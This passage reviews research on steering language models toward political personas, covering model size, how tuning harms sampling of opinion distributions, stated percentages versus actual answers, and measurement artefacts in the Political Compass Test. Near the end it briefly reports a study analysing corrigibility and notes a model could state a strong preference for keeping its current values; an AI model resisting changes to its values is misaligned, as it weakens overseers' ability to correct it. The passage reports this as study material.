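The usual explanation is that larger models know more about political ideologies and make better use of what the prompt contains. In the first version of their paper, Bernardelle and colleagues propose that greater capacity gives a model a fuller understanding of how personas differ. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that success at predicting a group's answers correlates more strongly with general knowledge than with instruction-following.

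The best evidence for the second part comes from comparing short and long persona descriptions. Debevc and colleagues used short descriptions that only named a political position and long ones that explained its economic and social principles in several sentences. The long descriptions generally pushed the larger models' positions further towards the economic extremes, but made no difference in models below 8B. The study included only three models that small, with 1B or 4B parameters, so any threshold could be anywhere between 4B and 8B and may differ between model families.

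If small models lacked only knowledge of the ideologies, the long descriptions should have helped them most, because the descriptions supply some of that knowledge. Debevc and colleagues suggest that small models can't combine the extra detail with each statement. Even when the prompt states a general principle, such as collective ownership, a model needs some reasoning to get from it to an answer about whether land should be a commodity.

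Part of larger models' advantage could also come from familiarity with the Political Compass Test, if they have memorized more of it. The test is widely available online, and Bernardelle and colleagues can't rule out that its statements, or typical answers to them, were in the training data. Debevc and colleagues similarly caution that models may rely on learned associations between persona labels and the wording of the statements, without representing an ideology as a person would.

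Neither group claims that steerability must rise with size. Debevc and colleagues describe their result as a pattern in the models they tested, not a general scaling law, and say it doesn't prove that size matters more than model family. Bernardelle and colleagues say their set of models is too limited to support broader conclusions about scale, and note that developers may have post-trained the small and large versions differently.

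## Voicing one requested stance versus reproducing a group's spread of opinion

Studies disagree about post-training partly because they gave models different tasks. A model arguing for a named stance should give the same answer every time, while a model answering for a group has to produce a mixture of answers in the right proportions. Post-training can make a model better at the first task and worse at the second.

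Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested mixtures directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told models which proportions to aim for and counted the models' answers. The table compares their design with those of four other studies.

| Study | Models compared | Steering prompt | Target | Measure | Result for tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
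| Liu, Diab and Fried | SFT, DPO and RLHF versions, no base models | Instruction naming a stance | One stance | Share of statements on the requested side | Better after preference tuning |
| Santurkar and colleagues | Base and tuned models from two companies | Description of a group | Distribution | Match with the group, from token probabilities | Mixed, though a tuned model had the smallest remaining gap |
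| Sorensen and colleagues | Three base and tuned pairs | Examples of one person's answers | That person's next answer | Probability of the real answer, and accuracy | Usually much worse on probability, slightly worse on accuracy |
| Hu and colleagues | 13 base and tuned pairs | Description of a group | Distribution | Match with the group, from token probabilities (base) or stated percentages (tuned) | Better on average |
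| Jang and colleagues | Three base and tuned pairs, plus the stages of OLMo 2 | Instruction stating the proportions, with examples for base models | Distribution | Match between 200 separate answers and the stated proportions | Worse |

The same change to a model can make it better at voicing a requested stance and worse at reproducing a group's spread of opinion. Suppose tuning raises the odds of the model's favoured answer to the fifth power. If the base model argues for a requested stance 60% of the time, its odds of doing so rise from 1.5 to 1 to 7.6 to 1, and the tuned model argues for that stance 88% of the time. Now suppose the prompt asks for the answers of a group in which 60% hold that view, and the base model again expresses it 60% of the time. The base model matches the group exactly, but the same tuning would raise its figure to 88%, which is 28 points too high.

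This doesn't explain why Hu and colleagues found an average benefit and Jang and colleagues found harm, since both teams wanted distributions. Their studies differ in whether the tuned models had to express the distribution by stating percentages or by giving one answer at a time.

### A group that splits 60/40

Suppose 60% of a town's residents support state ownership of the railways and 40% oppose it. Three hypothetical models answer as a resident of the town. The last column gives the *total variation distance*, the share of a model's answers that would have to change for its distribution to match the town's.

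| Model's answers | Gives the majority view | Agrees with a randomly chosen resident | Distance from the town's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always supports | 100% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Supports 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Supports 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |

The model that always supports state ownership follows its persona in a reasonable sense, because it gives the town's most common view. It also agrees with individual residents more often than the model that reproduces the town perfectly. But it leaves out the views of 40% of residents, and choosing answers by coin toss would represent the town's spread of opinion better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model for matching a group's most common answer, they trained it towards the behaviour in the first row.

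Real surveys show the same reversal. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) considers a hypothetical model that always gives a group's true majority answer. Its average distance from the group's real distribution was 0.71, about twice the 0.36 from giving every option an equal share.

A persona that never changes its answer isn't necessarily a problem, since most people don't change their minds each time someone asks. A hundred personas with fixed views could reproduce the town exactly if 60 supported state ownership and 40 opposed it. But their descriptions have to include whatever separates supporters from opponents, and short demographic descriptions often don't. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Hwang and colleagues,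 in which agreement between the survey answers of people with the same basic demographics was around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### One persona, fifty identical answers

Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents commonly give a model many personas, collect one answer from each, and add up the results. Jang and colleagues tested this method, known as silicon sampling, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used 100 personas, each specifying race, sex, age, education, income and party, and 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales. The average distance from the real respondents' answers was 0.46.

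To measure how much each persona's answers varied, GPT-4o answered 20 questions as each of five personas, 50 times per combination. In 57 of the 100 combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times, and in 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time. Nearly all the variety in the simulated population therefore had to come from differences between personas, which produced too little.

A poor choice of personas doesn't explain the error. Jang and colleagues repeated the survey with personas copied from the people who had answered each question, and the distance was 0.48, not significantly different from the first survey's.

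GPT-4o had the same difficulty when opinions played no part. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so its answers matched the instruction about which option should be more common but not the proportions.

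The model's probabilities were even more lopsided than these counts. The odds between the two answers rose from about 665 to 1 without the 70/30 instruction to about 2.5 million to 1 with it. Raising the temperature flattens such odds, but producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

GPT-4o could nevertheless describe distributions well. When Jang and colleagues asked it to state the percentage of the population that would choose each survey option, the distance from the real answers fell from 0.46 to 0.22. This took one request per question and no personas. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its stated percentages were closer to the survey (0.34) than the pooled persona answers (0.49).

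Meister and colleagues had documented this gap two years earlier. They steered five tuned models towards demographic and national groups, either with a persona prompt or with the group's answer distributions on five other questions. The topics included political attitudes and interest in particular books. Each model expressed a group's opinions in up to three ways: through its token probabilities, as a string of 30 sample answers, and as stated percentages. The table shows the average distance between the models' outputs and the groups' real answers.

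| Model | Token probabilities | 30 sample answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | not given | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic Haiku | not given | 0.309 | 0.254 |

All the token-probability scores, including GPT-4's, are worse than the 0.363 for equal shares, yet GPT-4's stated percentages came close to the best in the study. Santurkar and colleagues used token probabilities in their steering test, so the modest improvements they found may understate how accurately the models could have reported each group's opinions.

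Part of the gap between the last two columns is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the real distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. This applies equally to every model, but the gap varies. Producing samples instead of percentages increased the error by 9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 44% for Opus. Opus gave the most accurate percentages of the five models, so a model that can describe a group's opinions accurately won't necessarily produce accurate samples of them.

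The samples also exaggerated differences between groups. When asked about reading a given book, models playing Democrats answered "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for the Democrats in the study. Giving the models the group's real answers about other books greatly reduced this error.

### How tuning affects each ability

OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4o, so Jang and colleagues tested open models to see whether tuning causes the problem. They gave each model five target distributions, including a fair coin and an uneven five-way split. The table shows the average distance between the target and 200 answers.

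| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned model did worse on average in all three families, although tuned Llama came closer to a 70/30 split than its base model did. The base models weren't reliable either, and all of them missed both five-way targets by a wide margin. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so preference tuning can't be the only cause.

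In the 7B version of OLMo 2, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training doesn't always raise the error. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued Qwen's pretraining on a very large amount of additional text, had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base Qwen model's.

These comparisons have a weakness, because the base models saw three worked examples while the tuned models received a plain request in chat format. Jang and colleagues removed this difference in a further experiment that used the same prompt throughout. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned version to get the total change from tuning, then added different fractions of that change back to the base model. Qwen's error rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.29 with half of it, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52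 with 125%, which is more tuning than the developers had applied. OLMo 2's error also grew, though a quarter of the change made no difference.

This is strong evidence that the tuning itself damages sampling, at least in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the targets were coins and numbered options with known proportions, and Jang and colleagues didn't compare base and tuned models on survey questions. The link between tuning and GPT-4o's repetitive survey answers is therefore an inference, though a plausible one given how one-sided text-davinci-003 was in the study by Santurkar and colleagues.

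Instruction tuning made Llama-3.1-8B's separate answers less varied, but it didn't make the model worse at describing a distribution. When asked for a list of 20 answers in the right proportions, the base model could already do the task, with an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.06 after tuning.

This fits the average improvement that Hu and colleagues found, since they asked tuned models for percentages. When they read token probabilities instead, scores fell for every tuned model they checked, in many cases far below the score for predicting equal shares.

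### Whether stated percentages show what a model would say

A model's accurate description of a group's opinions can still be a poor guide to how the model answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, distinguish a model's *behaviour distribution*, the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, from its *knowledge distribution*, the percentages it states. They prompted three models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. All three were instruction-tuned, so the results can't show how tuning changed either distribution.

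The alignment scores below use Santurkar and colleagues' formula, where 1 is a perfect match with a country's answers. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model was most likely to choose the option with the highest stated percentage.

| Model | Alignment, behaviour | Alignment, knowledge | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 62.5% |
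| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 60.5% |

The stated percentages matched the countries better in every model, but on about 37% of questions they pointed to a different answer from the one the model would give. Testing a model by asking for percentages could therefore give the wrong idea of what it says when it plays a person from one of those countries.

The stated percentages were also no better at identifying a country's most common answer. On a measure that gives partial credit for neighbouring options, the two distributions scored within about 0.02 of each other in all three models. The advantage of the stated percentages was that they spread the answers out more, as real populations do.

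A spread-out distribution can score high even if it reflects little knowledge of the group. With no country named in the prompt, OLMo's stated percentages matched Mongolia's survey answers more closely than those of 64 of the other 65 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. The unusually even spread of Mongolians' answers largely explains this result. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.863 for Mongolia, and OLMo scored 0.888, only 0.025 higher. For the United States, equal shares would score 0.800, and OLMo scored 0.892, which is 0.092 higher.

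Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose mixing the two distributions, weighted so that the model's own preferred answer usually ranks first. Across six models and three sets of questions, this raised agreement with the model's top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but made the match to people's real opinions slightly worse, with the distance growing from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixing doesn't change what the model says in conversation.

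### Clear majorities and divided questions

Sharpening matters more when the group is more divided. If 95% of people agree, a model that always gives their answer overstates its share by only 5 percentage points. If people split evenly between two answers, a model that always gives one of them overstates its share by 50 points.

Hu and colleagues sorted questions by *normalized entropy*, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which base models did better. For a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, well within the range where base models did better.

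The tuned models did worse than the base models on divided questions, even though they could state percentages, the method that suits them best. But the base models' success there may partly reflect the same effect that favoured Mongolia. A model with no information about a group that gave every option an equal share would also do well on divided questions and badly on the others. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored only 1.2 overall, barely above the 0 that equal shares earn. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, so base models do have some information about groups. Comparing the base models with equal shares on the divided questions alone would help test how much of their success there comes from this effect.

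Training a base model on many people's behaviour can improve it without losing its spread of opinion. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained on data from psychology experiments, scored 8.5, which improved on the base model, and it kept the base model's strength on questions where people disagreed. The ordinary tuned version scored 16.6, mostly by doing better on questions where people agreed.

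When models state percentages, preference tuning can also raise a score that earlier training lowered. SFT lowered OLMo-2-32B's score from 15.9 to 11.3, and DPO then raised it to 19.8. In the 7B version, however, each stage made the score worse, as in the sampling tests by Jang and colleagues.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect when people disagreed about everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. It compared 20 answers from each model with the choices of ten people. When the people were evenly divided, many models chose one action almost every time, an error of nearly 50 percentage points, which is the largest possible. The error shrank for most models as people agreed more. Different models also tended to choose the same action, so pooling their answers wouldn't restore the missing views.

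Based on these results, Fröhling and colleagues hypothesize that persona prompts help most on divided questions, where the model has to be moved away from its default answer. When nearly everyone agrees, the default is probably already the majority answer, and persona details can only pull the model away from it. They note that earlier studies of text labelling found the opposite, with personas working better when human labellers agreed. This may be because people label a text in response to its content, whereas their survey answers depend more on who they are.

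### Which uses need which ability

Role-play and personal assistance mostly require one stance at a time. A user who asks for a debate opponent wants it to stay on the same side, and a vegan user wants a vegan recipe every time. A tuned model's consistency is an advantage for these purposes. It becomes a drawback when someone wants several different arguments for the same position. Liu, Diab and Fried found that preference tuning made such arguments less varied.

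An assistant sometimes has to infer what a user wants from their earlier choices. That task is closer to the one Sorensen and colleagues tested, and the overconfidence they found could lead an assistant to guess when it should ask the user.

To simulate a survey, a model must reproduce the spread of opinion. When a researcher only needs to estimate how a population would answer one question, asking a tuned model for percentages is cheaper and more accurate than polling personas. Models estimate the opinions of whole populations better than those of particular groups. Hu and colleagues selected questions on which groups differ strongly and found that naming a group lowered the scores of all five leading models they tested. Scores fell most for groups defined by how religious they are.

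Some simulations need a separate answer from each respondent, for example when the simulated people later talk to one another. A program can draw these answers at random from a model's stated percentages. This preserves those proportions for each question, but if the program draws each answer independently, a simulated respondent may hold a combination of views that few real people share.

Persona prompts don't guarantee realistic combinations of opinions either. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested how well versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 reproduced the correlations between opinions in the World Values Survey. Versions trained on Reddit posts from particular groups came closer than persona prompts to those groups' answers on individual questions. Persona prompts did slightly better on the correlations, but neither method reproduced the human pattern.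 The comparison is coarse because it uses the average answers of only ten groups.

Jang and colleagues offer a simple improvement for simulations that need individual answers. Their method, Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, keeps each persona's description but randomly varies the order of the options, the question's phrasing and the persona's position in the prompt, for 36 possible combinations. Each persona still answers only once per question. The method cut GPT-4o's distance from the real survey answers by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening of the prompt had very little effect.

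Almost any added variety would reduce the error of a model that keeps giving the same answer, so Jang and colleagues checked whether the new answers also reflected real differences between people. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans had the correct direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%. They can't explain why reordering the options changes the answers of an otherwise consistent model. The method relies on this sensitivity, which survey researchers would normally consider a defect. Its error also remained well above the 0.22 for stated percentages.

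For written responses, another option is to have a tuned model choose among a base model's replies. Kang and colleagues call this a "Tandem," and it kept most of the base model's variety.

None of these methods replaces a survey of people. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how various American groups would answer the same questions about politics and books. The workers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The model guessed somewhat better than the workers, but few researchers would accept such guesses as survey data. Researchers also can't check the model's estimate in advance for a population that nobody has surveyed.

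## Whether size itself explains the wider range

Larger models could have a wider reachable range for reasons that have little to do with parameter count. Small models may not process the questions correctly, or may fail only on unusual requests, and developers may train small and large models differently. Some researchers also report that larger models express firmer positions, which one might expect to make them harder to steer.

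### Small models that only look moderate

The Political Compass Test gives every answer a weight and adds up the weights separately for each axis. In the reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues, changing an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points per statement and the social score by 0.47. Agreement counts as right-wing on nine of the economic statements and left-wing on the other nine. Agreement moves the social score in one direction on 31 statements and in the opposite direction on 12.

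Suppose a model ignores the statements and always picks the first option, "strongly disagree". Its economic answers roughly cancel out. On the social axis, 19 statements have no counterpart to cancel them, and each moves the score by about half of 0.47, which puts the model about 19 × 0.235 ≈ 4.5 points from the centre. With the exact weights, Debevc and colleagues get 4.36. If the options appear in reverse order, the model always picks "strongly agree", and its score moves equally far the other way. The average over both orders is zero on both axes.

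Debevc and colleagues averaged over four arrangements of the options and answer letters, so a model that follows position or letters lands in the centre, as does one that guesses. This protects against mistaking a habit for a political lean, but it makes an inattentive model look moderate. (A model that always agrees, wherever "agree" appears, still ends up off-centre.)

Responding to the statements only some of the time has a similar effect, because it shrinks every score by the same proportion. A model might score −3 by default, −7 as a Marxist and +7 as a free-market advocate if it always responded to the statements. If it does so only 20% of the time and otherwise picks answers by their position, its balanced scores are −0.6, −1.4 and +1.4, so it appears centrist and barely affected by personas.

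Gemma 3 1B stayed near the centre with every persona, but that position can be misleading. With no persona, it chose one of the two "strongly" options for 79% of the economic statements and 78% of the social ones, and its answers cancelled out because they pointed in opposite directions. Gemma 3 27B, when told to be a centrist, chose the strong options for only 21% of the economic statements and 26% of the social ones.

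Order bias also varied with size in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which had models choose between priced options. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias, and GPT-4o had little or none.

A model that doesn't respond to a statement's content can't be steered on it, so inattention limits the range of opinions it can be made to express. Unlike resistance to a viewpoint, inattention would affect a test on any subject. Adding factual statements in the same format could help distinguish the two. If a 4B model answered those correctly in every order but its answers to the opinion statements still barely changed with the persona, inattention would not be the explanation.

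In the PersonaHub experiments, inattention could instead make a model's range look wider. Bernardelle and colleagues plotted each persona separately and always took the model's most probable answer. Debevc and colleagues found that choosing answers this way can hide a model's uncertainty, which then appears as sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. The 200,000 persona descriptions differ in many small ways that have nothing to do with politics, and those differences could spread out the model's answers.

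Uniformly random answers give scores with a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, their average distance from the centre is about 2.0, which is larger than the spread of any of the seven models Bernardelle and colleagues tested. A wide scatter of personas is therefore weak evidence that a model understands them. The experiments with political labels are more convincing, because random answers would not move the average persona several points in the requested direction.

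### Requests that combine unlikely traits

The political questionnaires don't show whether size helps with every request or mainly with difficult ones. Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of request by asking 7B and 70B models for statements from congruous and incongruous personas. The table gives the share of statements that supported the requested political stance.

| Model | Congruous, 7B → 70B | Incongruous, 7B → 70B |
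|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 with SFT | 90.0% → 86.3% | 63.8% → 75.6% |
| Tulu 2 with DPO | 93.5% → 90.6% | 69.5% → 81.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat (RLHF) | 93.4% → 94.1% | 78.7% → 78.5% |

Both larger Tulu models scored about 12 points higher than their smaller counterparts on incongruous personas, such as a liberal who wants a larger military, and slightly lower on congruous ones. Llama 2-Chat's scores hardly changed with size on either type. On race and gender, scores for incongruous personas rose with size in all three pairs, but only by 2.6 to 4.6 points.

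Size made even less difference when the prompt gave a stance but no demographic. Averaged over the three topics, the 7B and 70B versions of each model scored within 3 points of each other. The 7B Llama 2-Chat scored 89.1%, while the 70B Tulu model with SFT scored 81.9%, so post-training mattered more than size for these prompts.

The larger Tulu models' advantage appears when two parts of the prompt suggest different answers. A small model may follow the word "liberal" and neglect the stance, while a larger one is better at using both. Debevc and colleagues similarly found that only larger models benefited from longer persona descriptions. These results suggest that size mainly helps a model express unusual combinations of views and helps less with common positions, which small models can already express.

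Llama 2-Chat complicates this explanation, because its 7B version already did better on incongruous political personas than either of the small Tulu models. Meta's post-training may have taught the small model to handle such requests, or it may have prevented the large one from improving further. Meta and the Tulu developers used different data, so the scores can't be used to tell which is right.

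Larger models did consistently write more varied statements. From the smaller model to the larger, the average semantic distance between statements written for the same persona rose from 0.522 to 0.535 with SFT, from 0.431 to 0.478 with DPO, and from 0.353 to 0.415 in Llama 2-Chat. The extra parameters seem to have given the larger models more ways to argue for a stance, even where those models didn't support it more reliably.

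### Model family and prompt wording

Size alone does not seem to determine the range. In the PersonaHub experiments, coverage differed by 21 points among the four 7–8B models, almost as much as between the small and large Qwen models.

Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of an early Mistral-7B base model, yet its coverage was 9 points lower than that of Mistral's own later instruction-tuned model. Their base models are not identical, but the 9-point gap suggests that post-training can noticeably change coverage in models of the same size.

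Bernardelle and colleagues also checked whether larger models give more stable results when the prompt changes. Using 20,000 of the personas, they changed either the order of the four answer options or the wording of the instruction. They worded the instruction in three ways: asking for an opinion, asking which answer the persona would probably give, or telling the model that it is the persona.

Their stability score combines how far the average position moved, how much it varied between prompts on each axis, and how much the whole distribution of personas changed. A score of 1 means no change. Larger models were generally more stable than smaller ones when the options were reordered, but not when the instructions were reworded. With reordered options, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.89, but both scored 0.80 with reworded instructions. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.93 with reordered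 options and 0.68 with reworded instructions, where its 8B version scored 0.73.

This fits the explanation based on inattention, since a model that reads the options properly should give the same answer wherever they appear. Rewording is different because it changes the task slightly. Predicting which answer a persona would give is not quite the same as adopting the persona, and a larger model might respond to that difference because it follows the instruction more closely.

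Prompt wording has too little influence to explain the largest effects of size. Rewording the prompts moved the average position of Llama-3.1-70B by 0.73 units, while the right-authoritarian label moved it by more than 7 units on the social axis. Bernardelle and colleagues report that the models' relative coverage and spread stayed largely the same under the new wordings.

Some smaller differences are less certain. The left-libertarian label moved the large Llama only 0.28 points further to the economic left than the small one. Rewording alone had a larger effect, moving the large model's average economic position by 0.40 points, and the label experiment used only one instruction. In the tests by Debevc and colleagues, the language of the prompt also often shifted positions by 0.5 to 0.8 points, although it usually left the personas in the same order.

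### Firmer defaults and the reachable range

Larger models often lean further in one direction when nobody asks for a particular viewpoint. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven instruction-tuned models in 14 languages, using 11 prompt wordings in each. In Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and the multilingual Aya Expanse family, the larger models were generally more left-wing and libertarian. Aya Expanse 8B's results were near the centre and spread across several quarters of the compass, while the 32B version's results clustered in the libertarian-left quarter for almost all languages. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were partial exceptions to the general pattern.

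Language still mattered despite the tighter cluster. Of 91 language pairs, 28 had significantly different social scores in the small Aya model and 53 did in the large one. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models represent ideology with finer distinctions between languages. Alternatively, larger models may answer more consistently when the prompt is reworded, which would make even small differences between languages statistically detectable.

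The stronger lean of larger models may also be partly because they understand the statements better, a point Debevc and colleagues make about earlier reports that larger models are further from the centre. Gurgurov and colleagues tested steering only on Llama-3.1-8B, by changing its internal activity, so their results don't show whether the larger models' stronger default leanings were harder to shift.

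Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that language models develop value systems that become more coherent as the models grow. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders.

To test whether the choices fit a single ranking, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). In their model, the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

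Φ([*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap in average utility equals the square root in the denominator, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. If the gap is twice as large, it should do so 98% of the time. Preferences are coherent in this sense when one set of utilities predicts the choices well.

Larger models made more decisive choices, and their utilities predicted those choices better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The measurement problem from the political compass also applies here, because a small model that always chooses option A appears indifferent once its answers to the two option orders are combined. Larger models may therefore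 appear more coherent partly because they read the questions better.

Later work has challenged both the coherence and its connection with size:

- *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries. When the scale had no neutral option, the answers formed a ranking of countries. When it had one, GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally.
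- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the assumption that inconsistent choices are random noise around one ranking. The inconsistencies had a pattern that noise could not explain, even when the prompt and option order stayed the same.
- *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stated preferences from those that models reveal through their choices. It cites a study that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.
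- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility method on seven newer models and found high coherence in all of them. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 93.6% of new choices for Qwen3.5-9B and 93.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Among recent models, then, a small one can be as coherent as a large one on this test.

Even if larger models have firmer preferences, this would narrow their reachable range only if prompts did not shift their odds of agreement by enough to compensate. Suppose prompts can multiply or divide the odds of agreement by 9. They can move a model that agrees 50% of the time by default to between 10% and 90%, a range of 80 points. They can move a model that agrees 90% of the time by default only to between 50% and 99%, a range of 49 points. But if the same prompts change the second model's odds by a factor of 81, its range is 10% to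 99.9%, or about 90 points, which is wider than the first model's.

A firmer default therefore narrows the range if prompts have the same effect as before, but a stronger response to prompts can more than offset this, as it did in the tests by Debevc and colleagues. Gemma 3 4B gave left-wing answers to 56% of the economic statements by default, compared with 71% for the 27B version, yet the larger model had a much wider range between personas. Qwen3's range also widened with size, while its default share of left-wing answers rose from 55% at 4B to 67% at 32B.

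Once the larger Gemma models had adopted an extreme persona, their economic and social positions also varied less than usual across prompts, with a standard deviation as low as about 0.49 for the Marxist persona. A model can therefore be consistent in a requested position as well as in its default one.

Gemma 3 27B could be steered to positions far from its default more easily than to an even balance between the two sides. When told to be a centrist, it chose milder answers, but 64% of its economic answers were still left-wing, compared with 71% with no persona, and 71% of its social answers were still libertarian, compared with 70%. The test may partly explain this, since the centre of the Political Compass doesn't necessarily match what people call centrist in any particular country.

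Mazeika and colleagues also analyse corrigibility, here meaning a model's acceptance of changes to its values. This differs from steering by prompt. A model could state a strong preference for keeping its current values and still write a persuasive essay for an opposing view, because writing the essay doesn't change those values.

### Separating size from post-training

The three political studies that compare model sizes, by Bernardelle and colleagues, Debevc and colleagues, and Gurgurov and colleagues, used only instruction-tuned models. Their results could mean that larger base models can already be steered to a wider range of positions. They could equally mean that post-training works better on larger models, or that developers give their larger models more or different training.

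The Tulu models offer a partial comparison, because their developers trained SFT and DPO versions at two sizes. For incongruous political personas, going from 7B to 70B added 11.8 points with SFT and 12.0 with DPO. Switching from SFT to DPO added 5.7 points at 7B and 5.9 at 70B, so DPO did not work noticeably better on the larger model. But all four models had already been through SFT, which may be the stage where size matters.

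Serapio-García and colleagues also gave their personality tests to base models of several sizes. Among the tuned Llama 2 models, the two larger ones played a character more consistently than the 7B version, but size made no difference among the base models. Size may therefore help only after tuning, at least when the prompt is a plain instruction, because base models follow instructions poorly.

A more informative experiment would take one model family and apply the same post-training data and methods at every size. It would keep the base model and each intermediate stage, and test all of them with both instructions and examples. The researchers would balance the option order, include factual statements to detect inattention, and use the same personas throughout. The main quantity of interest would be

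(large tuned − small tuned) − (large base − small base),

where each term is the reachable range in percentage points. Two hypothetical outcomes show what it would reveal.

| Outcome | Base, small → large | Tuned, small → large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size widens the range before and after tuning | 20 → 50 | 40 → 70 | 0 |
| Size widens the range only after tuning | 20 → 20 | 40 → 70 | 30 |

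A study of tuned models alone would find the same 30-point increase in range whether or not it was present before post-training. Testing the base models as well would distinguish these cases. Since ranges can't exceed 100 points, researchers should also compare changes in the odds, which have no such limit.

Such an experiment would still not separate the number of parameters from what a larger model has learned. To do that, researchers could save copies of the large base model during pretraining, find one that knows about as much as the finished small model, and give that copy and the small model the same post-training. If their ranges were equal, the large model's usual advantage would come from its greater knowledge and skill, and a better-trained small model might reach the same range. If the large model's copy still had a wider range, that would be much stronger evidence for an effect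 of size itself.

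## Whether the findings hold for closed commercial models

Outside researchers can't run that experiment on closed commercial models, which they can reach only through the developer's service. Developers don't release the base versions or the intermediate stages, and they usually keep the parameter counts secret, so researchers can't cleanly compare base models with tuned ones, or small models with large ones. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues could still compare OpenAI's davinci with its tuned successors.

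Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* notes in its appendix that OpenAI provides no token probabilities for GPT-5. Without them, outsiders can't calculate the loss that Sorensen and colleagues used to compare base and tuned models. They can still measure how far a prompt shifts the opinions the released model expresses, and whether it shifts them further in some directions than in others.

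### Seven models and twelve political system prompts

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models over two days in May 2026. They accessed all seven through paid services, although two of them, DeepSeek v3.1 and Kimi K2, also have publicly available weights. Developers update their models often, so the results may not apply to later versions.

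Twelve system prompts each described an ideology in 70 to 250 words and told the model that it held those beliefs. They covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian), each at three intensities from moderate to hardline. A thirteenth prompt named no ideology. Every model responded to 70 statements ten times under each prompt, for 63,700 answers in total.

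The statements come from a quiz similar to the Political Compass, but with a neutral option among its five answers. It scores answers from 0 to 100 on four axes. The main results use the economic axis, where 100 is fully left-wing, and the society axis, which runs from tradition at 0 to progress at 100.

The choice of system prompt accounted for 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in society scores, while the choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Differences in how models responded to each prompt accounted for another 8.4% and 5.1%, so the models differed more in their responses to steering than in their overall lean.

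Bućan and colleagues concede that the prompts' share is high partly because they designed the prompts to span the political space. They argue that model identity's low share is a real finding, since a model that resisted steering would have raised it. But both shares are of the same total, so more extreme prompts lower model identity's share even if the models stay equally far apart.

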